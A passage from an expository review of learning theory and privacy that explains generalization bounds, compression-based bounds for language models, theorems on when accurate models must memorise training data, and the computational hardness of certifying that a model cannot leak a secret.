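The gap is also an average, so it can be small even when the network leaks information about a few records. If a network memorises ten mislabelled photographs out of 50,000, they add only 0.02 percentage points to the gap. Del Grosso and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models memorised secrets before they began to overfit.

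So even a tight bound on the gap would not guarantee privacy. But learning theorists face the same obstacle as anyone trying to bound a deep network's leakage, and they also have to use cruder quantities.

### Counting the possible models

If someone fixes a model before collecting any data, its error rate on n random records behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this rate falls short of the true error rate by more than g is at most e^(−2ng²).

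Training invalidates this argument, because it searches for a model with a low error on these particular records and may find one that merely got lucky. A proof can deal with this by ruling out a lucky result for every model that training could have produced. If there are M such models, the probability that any of them gets this lucky is at most M × e^(−2ng²). Setting this equal to a small δ and solving for g shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

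gap ≤ √((ln M + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings. With a million examples, the formula gives a bound of about 74 on a gap that cannot exceed 1. Xu and Raginsky's formula gives the same figure if we replace the unknown I with the only upper limit we have on it, the total number of bits in the parameters.

| Bits needed to specify the model | Bound on the gap with a million examples |
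|---|---|
| 16 billion (16 per parameter) | 74 |
| 1 billion (1 per parameter) | 19 |
| 2.9 million | 1 (vacuous) |
| 29,000 | 0.1 |

To prove that the gap is at most 0.1, we would have to specify the model in about 29,000 bits, a little more than an uncompressed CIFAR-10 photograph takes up.

If the parameters are continuous, M is infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by counting the different ways the models can label a set of inputs. The *VC dimension* of a class of models is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide some sets of three points in a plane in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For a class with VC dimension d, the bound on the gap is roughly proportional to √(d/n). This bound is vacuous for overparameterised networks, whose VC dimension is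 larger than the number of examples.

### Networks that fit random labels

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and found that standard networks still had the capacity to learn all of them. On new images with random labels, any network is wrong 90% of the time, because there are ten classes and the labels are unrelated to the pictures. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks also fit the training images almost perfectly, but they classify most new images correctly.

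A bound that depends only on the network's design, the number of examples and the training error has practically the same value for correct labels as for random ones. It must be large enough to cover the 90-point gap between training and test error with random labels, so it can't be much lower with correct ones.

One response is to count only the networks that training is likely to produce on real data. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter proved that even this may not help if the bound relies on *uniform convergence*, the method behind the bounds described so far. This method requires that, on nearly every dataset, all the models under consideration have a training error close to their true error.

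A simplified example with invented numbers shows the problem. Each input contains a pattern that indicates its class and a large amount of random noise. The pattern adds 1 point to the classifier's score for the correct class. During training, the classifier also fits the noise in each training record, which adds another 2 points to that record's score. The noise in a new input is unrelated to the noise in the training records, so it adds about 0. Training records therefore score about 3 and new inputs about 1. Both scores are positive, so the classifier is always right and the gap between training error and test error is zero.

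If we reverse the noise in every training record, each score becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the classifier gets all the records wrong. If positive and negative noise are equally likely, this reversed dataset was as likely to occur as the real one. So for every dataset, training could have produced a classifier that is wrong on all of it and right almost everywhere else. Uniform convergence therefore can't give a bound much below 1 here, although the true generalization gap is zero.

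Nagarajan and Kolter proved this for a linear classifier and bell-curve noise, so their theorem doesn't show how large the problem is for a typical deep network. The example also matters for privacy, because a score of 3 identifies a training record. Comparing accuracy on training data and new data wouldn't reveal the memorised noise, since it causes no errors.

### No estimate is accurate everywhere

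In 2020, Jiang and colleagues tested more than a dozen published measures of this kind and found none that was tight in every case. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on every possible method that estimates a model's true error from the model and its training set. If the class of models has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, no such method is accurate to better than about 1/8 for all learning algorithms and all distributions of data.

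We can illustrate the proof with 1,000 pictures that the class can label in every possible way. We choose the true label of each picture by tossing a coin and put 500 of them in the training set. One learning algorithm ignores the data and always outputs the same labelling, which happens to be the true one, so its error is 0. Another algorithm reproduces the 500 training labels and tosses a coin for each remaining picture. It gets about half of the remaining pictures wrong, so its error over all 1,000 is about 25%.

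In both cases, the estimator receives 500 labelled pictures and a model that fits them and looks random on the rest, so it cannot determine which algorithm produced the model. An estimate of 12.5% is wrong by 12.5 points, or 1/8, in both cases, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. An upper bound valid for both algorithms must be at least 25%, which is very loose for the algorithm with no errors. With far fewer than d/2 examples, the unavoidable error of the estimate rises from 1/8 towards 1/4.

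The estimator might do better if it could take into account which algorithm produced the model, but Gastpar and colleagues proved that this approach involves a trade-off. If an algorithm learns certain tasks well, there are other tasks on which it fails, and the failure may not be detectable from the training data.

One example uses strings of bits. The label says whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, and the algorithm must learn which positions count. Any two different choices of positions give labels that disagree on exactly half of all strings. If there are fewer training examples than positions in the string, more than one choice fits the data, and the algorithm must favour some choices over others. Its error is 0 if it picks the true one and 50% if it picks a wrong one, but the training set can look the same either way. In a version with 11 possible labels,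 every estimator of the algorithm's error is off by at least 0.45 in more than 40% of cases, while tossing a coin to decide whether the algorithm has succeeded would be wrong in 50%.

### What the theorems leave possible

Like the No Free Lunch theorem, these results cover many tasks in which the labels follow no useful pattern, unlike the labels on real photographs of cats and dogs. Gastpar and colleagues argue that neural networks can represent the odd-or-even rules and that some designs can learn a suitable set of them by ordinary training, so the second theorem applies to at least some networks. They grant that other researchers may reasonably dispute how far the theorems apply to published bounds.

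Neither theorem excludes a bound that is tight for a particular network on a particular task. Gastpar and colleagues suggest two ways to get bounds that are tight more generally. A theorem could specify the distributions for which its bound is meant to be tight, or make assumptions about the training algorithm that rule out learning tasks like the one with the bits.

A developer who only wants to know a model's error rate can test it on records not used for training. With 10,000 such records and 95% confidence, the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, however many parameters the network has. Gastpar and colleagues exclude this method because measuring the error after training gives little insight into why a network generalises. Privacy has no equally simple test, because measuring leakage requires the best possible attack.

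### Shorter descriptions

The formula that counts models treats them all alike. A *PAC-Bayes* bound gives each model h a weight P(h), chosen before anyone has seen the data, and uses ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln M. The weights must add up to at most 1, so only a few models can have large ones. A natural choice is to favour models with short descriptions. If the description of a model takes L bits in a suitable code, its weight can be 2^(−L), and with probability at least 1 − δ,

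gap ≤ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

This bound holds for every distribution, but it is low only if training finds a model with a short description. In the example with 1,000 pictures, the true labels are coin tosses, so they take about 1,000 bits to describe. With 500 examples, the bound on the gap is about 83 percentage points, even for the algorithm whose error is zero.

Adding random noise to a network's parameters can lower the bound, because the parameters don't need to be specified precisely if small changes to them hardly affect the predictions. For a noisy network, the divergence between the distribution of its parameters and the distribution P replaces ln(1/P(h)). With the best choice of P, the average of this divergence over training sets equals the mutual information I. PAC-Bayes bounds therefore use a quantity that researchers can calculate to put an upper limit on I, which appears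 in Xu and Raginsky's formula.

Dziugaite and Roy used this approach in 2017 to prove non-vacuous bounds for networks that classify handwritten digits and have far more parameters than training examples. Their bounds apply to a version of the network with noise added to its parameters, not to the original network.

### Bounds for language models

The bound depends on the number of bits needed to describe the model, divided by the number of training examples. Developers who want the best language model for a given amount of computation use about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. But earlier proofs could not count each token as an example, because the tokens in a document are not independent. They had to count each document as one example, and language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi,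 Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that compressing a model enough for such a bound, by a factor of more than 100, severely degrades its performance.

Finzi and colleagues build on a method that counts tokens instead. They measure the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. For a vocabulary of V tokens, their bound is

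loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C + rounding loss.

C is the length of the model's description in nats, divided by the number of training tokens. Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. The rounding loss is the increase in loss from storing the parameters less precisely.

In their typical case, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and parameters are rounded to 3 bits, so C is about 1/9. The main penalty for description length, C ln V, adds about 1.2 nats. Smoothing, described below, adds 0.5, rounding adds 0.1, and the variation in the loss adds 0.03. Together these add about 1.8 nats to a training loss of around 2, giving a bound of about 3.8 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% for the correct token. A random guess gives that token a probability of 1 in 50,000, so the bound is not vacuous, but it is nearly twice the training loss.

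Part of the improvement over earlier work comes from better mathematics. The main term in the older token-based bound grew with √C instead of C, and in this example it would have been about 2.6 nats instead of 1.2.

The bound applies to a rounded and smoothed version of the model. Smoothing is necessary because a model can give a token a probability of almost zero, so its loss has no upper limit. Finzi and colleagues therefore mix the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary, which has a weight of about 10% in the example. The bound also covers only how well the model would predict a freshly drawn next token in each context from the training text, so it doesn't directly limit the loss on new documents.

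### Describing the training instead of the parameters

Rounding uses the same number of bits for every parameter, even if the network has learned very little. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to repeat the training instead. A "teacher" network trains on real text, and a "student" network trains only on text the student itself generates.

At each step, a program generates candidate batches of text from the student, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce. It uses the teacher to select one of them in a way that gives the selected batches the same distribution as text generated by the teacher. The student trains on the selected batch, and the program records only that batch's position in the list of candidates. Anyone who has these positions can repeat the student's training exactly, without the teacher or the real text.

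The number of bits per step is roughly the divergence between the teacher and the student. If the two agree, the first candidate works and takes only a few bits to record. If the teacher gives a batch 1,000 times the probability that the student does, the program may have to go through about 1,000 candidates, and recording the position of the chosen one takes about 10 bits.

For large batches, this search would take far too long. But the bound only requires that a short description exists, so Qiu and colleagues skip the search and measure the divergence during training. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. They also prove that the description's actual length is very unlikely to differ much from the length they calculate. For a model with 100 million parameters, they estimate the difference at less than 1%.

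For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, describing the model takes about 1 bit per parameter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and Σ at about 0.1, the formula of Finzi and colleagues then bounds the generalization gap at roughly 0.7 nats. Storing 4 bits per parameter would raise the bound to about 2.1 nats, even if rounding did not increase the loss.

Qiu and colleagues report figures for models that predict web text one character at a time, where a random guess among the 96 characters has a loss of 4.56 nats:

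| Training data | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion characters | 1.7 million | loss at most 1.51 nats |
| 2 billion characters | 247 million | loss at most 1.38 nats |
| 20 characters per parameter | 247 million | gap at most 0.26 nats |

The true loss also falls as the models grow. Finzi and colleagues note that the true gap is extremely small for language models that see their training text only once or a few times, so nearly all of the 0.26 nats is looseness in the bound.

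Larger models also had shorter descriptions than smaller ones with the same loss. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of how much a network has learned from its data, which helps explain why bounds that count parameters are so loose. Bits per parameter fall steadily as models grow, and if that trend continued, the certified gap would eventually vanish. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound on its loss was lowest after about one pass and then rose, because the description grew faster than the training loss fell.

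The certificate applies to a smoothed version of the student, not to the teacher, the model that learned from real text. If a developer released the student instead of the teacher, the description would also limit the student's leakage, since the student can't contain more information about the real text than the recorded positions do. For a billion parameters, that limit is about a billion bits. If the 20 billion training tokens contain about 3 bits each, the student can hold at most around 2% of that information. This rules out wholesale copying of the training text, but a billion bits is enough to store 75 million four-digit PINs.

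### A bound for reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning can make the description much shorter, because it only has to cover the change to an existing model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this to training in which a language model generates answers, a program checks them, and correct answers become more likely.

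Researchers trained a large add-on to Qwen3.5-4B, a public model with four billion parameters, for each of four kinds of task. They then trained a much smaller add-on to imitate each large one, using only 3,984 parameters, each rounded to one of five values. The small add-ons kept 84–97% of the large ones' accuracy.

The bound is a lower limit on accuracy for new questions. With 95% confidence, their formula puts it this far below the accuracy they measured on a sample of 4,096 questions:

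| Task | Questions available | Bits in the description | Distance below measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points |

These distances agree with the 6–11 points that Zhu, Alur and Kang report. For database queries, they also give a lower bound of 0.56 on the average reward used in training. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed one. The measured average is 0.64 for the small add-on and 0.04 for the original model. Because this reward has a wider range, their formula should put the bound about 0.12 below the measured value instead of 0.08, so they may have left out the allowance for testing on a sample.

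The bound covers Qwen3.5-4B with the small, rounded add-on, but not with the large one. It assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. The proof also treats the original model as fixed in advance, so it would not apply as it stands if that model had already learned from some of the same questions.

A simple test would have given a tighter guarantee. Each stage of training used at most 12,800 questions (200 steps of 64), which left hundreds of thousands unused. Testing the large add-on with 4,096 of the unused questions would have certified its accuracy to within about 2.4 points, without any compression. The compression bound adds an explanation. The small add-on can't have memorised the answers to hundreds of thousands of questions, because its description is only a few thousand bits long.

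Such a short description also limits leakage. With a simple fixed-length code, every possible small add-on takes 12,036 bits, so none can contain more than 12,036 bits of information about the questions. If the 456,285 mathematics questions are independent, the formula at the start of this section limits membership inference to about 55% accuracy, averaged over all the questions. But 12,036 bits could still store about 1,500 characters of text from a single question.

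## Must an accurate model leak something about its training data?

Suppose the best available upper bound allows a language model to contain a billion bits of information about its training text. The bound may be loose, or an accurate model may have to store that much. An upper bound can't show which is true, so some researchers prove lower bounds on how much information any sufficiently accurate model must contain about its training data, whatever algorithm produced it.

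### Records that are the only one of their kind

Large collections of images and text usually have a long tail, with a few common kinds of record and very many rare ones. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows why a model must memorise to be accurate on such data.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 scans to suggest one of many diagnoses. A tenth of all scans belong to 1,000 unusual kinds, each accounting for one scan in 10,000. Another tenth belong to 100,000 extremely rare kinds, each accounting for one scan in a million. The training set will contain about 370 scans that are the only example of an unusual kind, and about 990 that are the only example of an extremely rare kind.

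Assume that scans of one kind don't help diagnose scans of another. The 370 unusual kinds make up 3.7% of future scans and the 990 extremely rare kinds only 0.1%, so nearly all the benefit of learning from single examples comes from the 370. But each of the 1,360 kinds appears exactly once in the training data, so the data doesn't distinguish the 370 from the 990. To gain the 3.7 points, the training program has to fit all 1,360 examples.

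Feldman also calculates the effect for a standard long-tailed distribution, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds, 50,000 records and ten equally common labels, about 17% of the training records are each the only one of their kind. Even the best algorithm gets about 15% of new records wrong, because it has never seen their kind. An algorithm that doesn't fit these one-off records gets about another 7% wrong, because 8% of new records belong to kinds that occurred once in training, and a blind guess among ten labels is wrong nine times in ten.

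The same reasoning explains why accurate networks fit some wrong labels. If the only scan of its kind has the wrong diagnosis, no other record can reveal the mistake, so the recorded diagnosis is still the best guess.

Feldman measures how far a model has memorised a record's label by how much more likely the model is to predict that label when the record is in the training data than when it is left out. For a single example in the ten-label case, the two probabilities are about 100% and 10%. An adversary who answers "member" whenever the model predicts the recorded label is then right 95% of the time, so the model does leak whether the record was in its training data.

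Differential privacy with ε = 1 and a negligible δ would prevent this, but the model could then correctly predict such a record's label at most 27% of the time. Its total error would be at least 5.8 points above the minimum. Most of the added error falls on rare groups, and Feldman uses this to explain why private training and model compression reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others.

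### Details that have nothing to do with the task

A label takes up only a few bits, so a model could memorise labels without storing the rest of each record. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks for which memorising labels alone isn't enough for high accuracy.

In one of them, each kind of record fixes the values of some features and leaves the others random. Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no features and each kind fixes 400 of them. The model has one record of a kind, which isn't enough to show which 400 features are fixed. A new record of the same kind agrees with it on those 400 and about half of the others, or about 5,200 in total. A record of another kind agrees on about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The difference is four standard deviations, so the model can usually recognise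 the kind by comparing whole records. If it kept only 1,000 of the features, the difference would shrink to 1.3 standard deviations and it would make many mistakes. It therefore has to store most of the record, although 96% of the features are noise.

Brown and colleagues proved that, for one task, any learner with an error close to the minimum must store an amount of information proportional to nd about its n training records of d bits each. They count only what the model would reveal to someone who already knows the exact distribution of the data, which excludes general knowledge about the population. In a second task, a simplified form of predicting the next symbol in a text, an almost optimal model contains nearly all the information in a large subset of its training records.

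These theorems don't establish that an attacker could extract the information in a reasonable time. But Brown and colleagues also trained simple classifiers and neural networks on artificial data of this sort. An attacker who could only query the models recovered single examples very successfully, for instance by searching for the input that a model most confidently assigned to a given kind.

Both arguments rely on simplified data. Brown and colleagues assume in their proofs that different kinds of record are unrelated, but real records can be related. For example, a radiologist who has never seen a certain implant can often still recognise a fracture next to it. Brown and colleagues expect weaker results to hold without this assumption. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how closely such settings resemble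 typical datasets.

### Why an accurate average can reveal its members

Other lower limits come from *stochastic convex optimisation*, a simple mathematical model of training. The learner chooses a vector w of d numbers, usually with length at most 1. Each record defines a convex loss that can't change abruptly as w changes. From n records, the learner tries to find a w whose average loss over the whole population is within ε of the lowest possible. Good algorithms need about 1/ε² records, however large d is. This resembles overparameterised networks, which also learn from fewer records than they have parameters.

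Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proved that the information in w nevertheless grows with d. For every algorithm that reaches accuracy ε from n records, there is a distribution for which the mutual information between w and the training set is at least proportional to d/(ε⁵n⁶), apart from logarithmic factors. This holds even for a simple problem in which each record is a list of d numbers, each either 1/√d or −1/√d, and the loss is the squared distance between w and the record. The best w is then the population's average.

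Suppose both values are equally likely and the learner publishes the average of 100 records, so each record contributes a hundredth of itself. An adversary can test whether a candidate record was among them by multiplying it by the published average, number by number, and adding up the products. The total is about 0.01 for a member and about 0 for anyone else. If d is 10,000, chance variation in the total has a standard deviation of 0.001, so the gap is ten standard deviations. If d is 100, the gap is only one standard deviation.

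A learner who knew that both values were equally likely could publish zeros and reveal nothing about the training data. The theorem applies because the learner doesn't know the distribution and has to be accurate for every possible one.

When d is much larger than n, the Xu–Raginsky bound on the generalisation gap is vacuous here, although the true gap is at most about 1/√n. The model does contain all that information, so the bound is loose because of the step that converts information into a bound on the gap.

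Livni's theorem doesn't determine how many records the information concerns, because one record alone can contain d bits. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses *conditional mutual information*. In this setup, 2n records are arranged in n pairs, and a coin toss for each pair decides which record goes into the training set. Conditional mutual information measures how much the model reveals about the coin tosses to someone who has all 2n records. Each pair adds at most one bit, so a high value means the leakage concerns many records.

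Attias and colleagues proved that for every accurate learner there is a distribution that makes this quantity at least proportional to 1/ε², or to 1/ε if the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at some minimum rate. Both bounds roughly match the number of records that the best algorithms need, so an algorithm that uses no more data than necessary must reveal the membership of a constant fraction of its training set. They also constructed an efficient adversary that identifies such a fraction with a fixed probability, while the chance that it mistakes even one of n new records for a training record can be made arbitrarily small.

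The proof requires d to be at least about n² log n. For 10,000 records, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly a billion numbers per record, far more than a photograph contains. The limit also doesn't grow with the amount of data available. A developer who has a million records but needs only 10,000 for the desired accuracy can train on a random 10,000, and the model will reveal nothing about the other 990,000.

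### How more data reduces the need to memorise

In the example with 10,000 features, the model has to store the whole record because it has seen only one of that kind. With 20 records, it can easily find the 400 fixed features because they are the same in all 20, while the chance that a given random feature is the same in all 20 is about 1 in 500,000. The model can then store the fixed features and discard the rest.

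In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculate how fast the need to memorise falls. The ordinary data-processing inequality guarantees only that processing can't add information. A strong one guarantees that a particular noisy step preserves at most a fraction ρ of the information, where ρ is less than 1.

Feldman and colleagues apply it to a new record. The model contains information about this record only through training records of the same kind, which weakly resemble it. At most a fraction ρ of the model's information about those training records is also information about the new one. Classifying the new record requires a certain minimum of information about it, so the model must contain at least 1/ρ times that minimum about those training records. They then subtract the information that describes the kind in general,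 which leaves the excess memorisation.

If each kind forms a cloud of points around a centre, with bell-curve noise in d dimensions, ρ is about n/d for n training records, so the model must memorise about d/n bits. With d = 10,000, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, this is 10,000 bits for one record, 1,000 for ten and 100 for a hundred. These are totals, so the amount per record falls from 10,000 bits to one. Simple algorithms come close to these figures. When each kind fixes some features and leaves the others random, the total falls much faster, to about a quarter of its previous value with each additional record.

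More data doesn't remove the long tail, since a larger collection also contains more rare kinds. Feldman and colleagues argue that language models face the same problem, because predicting the next word in an unusual context means recognising a small cluster of similar contexts. They also cite an estimate that attackers could extract at least 0.852% of the training data of the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. The extracted text included personal addresses and URLs that seem of little use for predicting language in general, so the theorems don't show that all of this leakage was necessary.

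### Can compression avoid the leak?

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, claim that good generalisation does not require memorisation in the examples of Attias and colleagues. They take any trained model, project it onto a much smaller number of randomly chosen dimensions, add noise, and map it back to the original space. On average over the random projections, the new model has almost the same generalisation gap as the old one. Yet no adversary can reliably identify a constant fraction of the training set from the new model. An adversary who does so with some probability is at least as likely to mistake a new record for a training record.

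The two results are compatible, as Sefidgaran and colleagues explain. The lower limit assumes that w has length at most 1, whereas the new model's squared length grows at least as fast as n³. Most of that length is random error, which hides the traces of individual records. In the main example the loss is linear in w, so these errors cancel out on average.

This exception is narrow, however. Attias and colleagues also proved their limit for models of any length, using a modified loss that penalises long ones. With squared distance as the loss, such a long model would be extremely inaccurate. The compression result still covers that loss, but only for the generalisation gap, which is easy to keep small, since a model that ignores its training data has a gap of zero.

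Sefidgaran and colleagues also give a version that nearly preserves the average loss on new data for the linear example. Its projection depends on the data distribution, which the learner doesn't know, and an adversary might still succeed if the data came from another distribution. Their reply is therefore more convincing as a repair to a generalisation bound than as an argument against the need to memorise.

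### What has to stay fixed for memorisation to be necessary

An algorithm's exact output may reveal much more than accuracy requires. For example, an average printed to 15 decimal places can contain a lot of information about individual records. Livni points out that rounding the output w to the nearest point on a fine grid loses little accuracy and reveals no more than w itself does.

Some algorithms also store more than the task requires. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its entire training set by design, even when there are so many records of each kind that a short description of each kind would be enough.

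The lower limits hold for every algorithm, so they depend only on the task, which here includes the number of records, the required accuracy and what the learner knows in advance. Brown and colleagues note that a learner who knew the exact distribution could write down the best classifier without looking at the data. Public data can supply part of that knowledge, which may be one reason private training works so much better on networks already trained on ImageNet.

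To calculate how many bits a hospital's model must memorise, we would need to know how often each rare kind of scan occurs and prove that no other scans help to classify it. These theorems make it plausible that part of a high bound for a real network reflects actual leakage about rare records, but they don't establish how large that part is.

### Features that reveal more than the task needs

People sometimes send an online service a processed version of a photograph, called a representation, instead of the photograph, hoping it will contain only what the service needs, for instance to recognise a smile. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* that a useful representation generally cannot be limited in this way.

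They don't count anything that the service could infer from the correct label alone, since users have to reveal the label anyway. For every other attribute of the input, they measure the factor by which the representation improves the best guess. If every label is possible for every input, this factor is, for some attribute, at least as large as the improvement in guessing the label. For example, if a representation raises the accuracy of detecting smiles from 50% to 80%, it must also make a correct guess of some other attribute at least 1.6 times as likely.

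Suppose people label photograph A as smiling 80% of the time and photograph B as smiling 20% of the time. A representation that helps predict the label must at least partly distinguish A from B. The label alone doesn't identify the photograph, so the representation gives information about the photograph even to someone who knows the label. If the photograph determined the label, the service could receive the label itself and learn nothing further.

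The attribute in the theorem may be contrived and harmless, but Stadler and colleagues cite an experiment in which a gender classifier's features also revealed people's race. Their theorem also covers the gradients that participants share when they train a model together, so a useful update must reveal something about the participant's records beyond their labels.

### How much do language models store?

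Training may not be able to use all the space in a network's parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much it uses by training small language models on random strings. Such strings are unpredictable, so a model can do better than chance only by memorising them. The higher the probability a model gives a string, the fewer bits are needed to encode it, and the number of bits saved is the number stored. As they added more strings, the total rose and then stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

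The figure depends on what the model learns. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts that the model saw 1,000 times each. Reducing the precision to 8 bits made no difference, but reducing it to 4 bits lowered the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and a different family of networks, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

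These are measurements of capacity, and a model trained on real text also uses its parameters for general patterns. To separate memorisation from those patterns, Morris and colleagues counted only what a model contained about a text beyond what a larger reference model could already predict. With more training text, this memorisation grew until the model reached capacity, then declined as general patterns became more useful than individual passages.

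A model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. If it is trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is one bit for every 520 tokens. From measurements of this kind, Morris and colleagues predict that membership inference can't work reliably on the average record for most modern language models. Individual records may still be much more exposed.

An attacker may also be unable to extract what a model has stored. The measurement starts from the correct text and calculates how much the model shortens its code, but an attacker has to find the text. If the model shortens the code of a random 64-bit key from 64 bits to 34, it has stored 30 bits about the key, but the attacker's best single guess still has only about a 1 in 17 billion chance of being correct.

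Getting a model to produce a text does not prove that the model stored it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training record that contains the value of 2¹⁰⁰, which a model could calculate without having seen that record.

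## Can a trained model be certified not to leak?

A model can store part of a secret without any user being able to extract it. A developer with a finished model may therefore want a guarantee only that no prompt from a declared set will make the model print the secret, rather than a limit on everything its parameters contain. This guarantee still covers every attack that uses those prompts, however the attacker finds them. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) studied how much computation it takes to prove such a guarantee.

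The certifier is assumed to have a complete description of the model, while the adversary sees only its output. The certifier must fix in advance the set of allowed prompts, the decoding rule (how the model's probabilities for the next token are turned into text) and a *judge*, a program that decides whether an output counts as a leak.

### Finding a leak and ruling one out

Checking whether a given prompt leaks takes one run of the model and one run of the judge. The question "Does any prompt leak?" therefore belongs to NP, the class of questions for which a computer can quickly check a short proof that the answer is yes. ("Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) The hardest questions in NP are called *NP-complete*, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every question in NP. The class co-NP contains the questions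 for which a computer can quickly check a short proof that the answer is no. "Are all the prompts safe?" belongs to co-NP, because one leaking prompt proves that they are not.

Feng and Stiller proved that, with deterministic decoding, deciding whether some prompt makes a model leak is NP-complete, and certifying that none does is co-NP-complete. Unless NP and co-NP are equal, which most researchers doubt, no method of proof can provide a short, quickly checkable certificate for every safe model.

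Their proof starts from a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or D is false, or G is true". It has a solution if some choice of values meets all the conditions. For each puzzle, Feng and Stiller construct a small network that reads its prompt as a list of values. One artificial neuron checks each condition, and another checks whether all of them hold. The network prints the secret if they do and something harmless otherwise. A leaking prompt is then a solution to the puzzle, so certifying the network means proving that the puzzle has no solution. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ prompts to rule out, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every puzzle.

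The reduction for ElGamal encryption works the same way, but the hard problem in ElGamal protects the secret, while in certification it hinders the certifier. It also hinders an attacker looking for a leak, but the attacker needs only one leaking prompt and may find it by luck.

This worst-case result rules out a fast method that works for all models (if P ≠ NP), but a fast method could still exist for most deployed models, which aren't built to print a secret in return for solving a puzzle. Feng and Stiller also describe a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can handle every puzzle without being rebuilt. Certifying it is co-NP-complete when all the prompts begin with a given text. The text contains the puzzle, the user adds the values, and the transformer works through the conditions before it answers. This transformer is an idealised design that nobody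 has trained.

### When the answers are random

Language models usually pick each token at random, so the same prompt may cause a leak in some runs and not in others. A developer might accept a leak probability of up to 1% for every prompt. Checking this limit exactly can be hard even for one prompt. If the model uses 100 random bits to pick its tokens, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible runs, and the certifier must count how many of them leak.

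The class PP consists of questions about whether more than half of a program's possible runs have a certain result. Certifying a limit on the leak probability requires answering such a question for every prompt. Feng and Stiller proved that this problem is complete for the corresponding class, co-NP^PP, for any fixed limit between 0 and 1. Computer scientists believe that this class is much harder than co-NP. If the limit is exactly zero, the problem is only co-NP-complete, because one leaking run is enough to show that the model exceeds the limit.

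The extra difficulty comes from requiring an exact answer. If a prompt's leak probability exceeds the limit by 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, no practical number of trial runs will reveal the excess. If the developer knows that every prompt's leak probability is well above or well below the limit, a moderate number of runs can show whether any one prompt exceeds it, though the certifier still has to check all the others. Counting is also unnecessary if the only random step is a final draw from a table of probabilities, since the certifier can add up the entries for leaking outputs. In ordinary text generation, however, each random token influences later ones, and Feng and Stiller show that the problem can then be as hard as the general case.

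### Models that are easier to certify

Transformers combine information from different parts of a prompt using *attention*. An attention head computes a weighted average over several positions, with weights that depend on the tokens there. A global head averages over the whole prompt, while a local head averages over only the last few tokens.

Suppose a model has a single global head and chooses between two answers, one of which is a leak. Its score for leaking has the form β + A/B, where β is a constant, A and B are sums with one term per token, and B is always positive. The model leaks if the score is positive, which is equivalent to

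A + βB > 0.

The left side is again a sum with one term per token, so the certifier can maximize it by picking the token with the largest term at each position. If this maximum isn't positive, no prompt makes the model leak.

Local attention layers before the global head make each term depend on R consecutive tokens. The certifier goes through the prompt from left to right and stores the best total so far for each possible combination of the last R − 1 tokens. With two possible tokens and R = 10, it considers only 1,024 windows at each position, even though there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts of length 1,000. Feng and Stiller proved that this method is fast if the vocabulary stays fixed and R grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. It would still be of little use for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion combinations of just three consecutive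 tokens.

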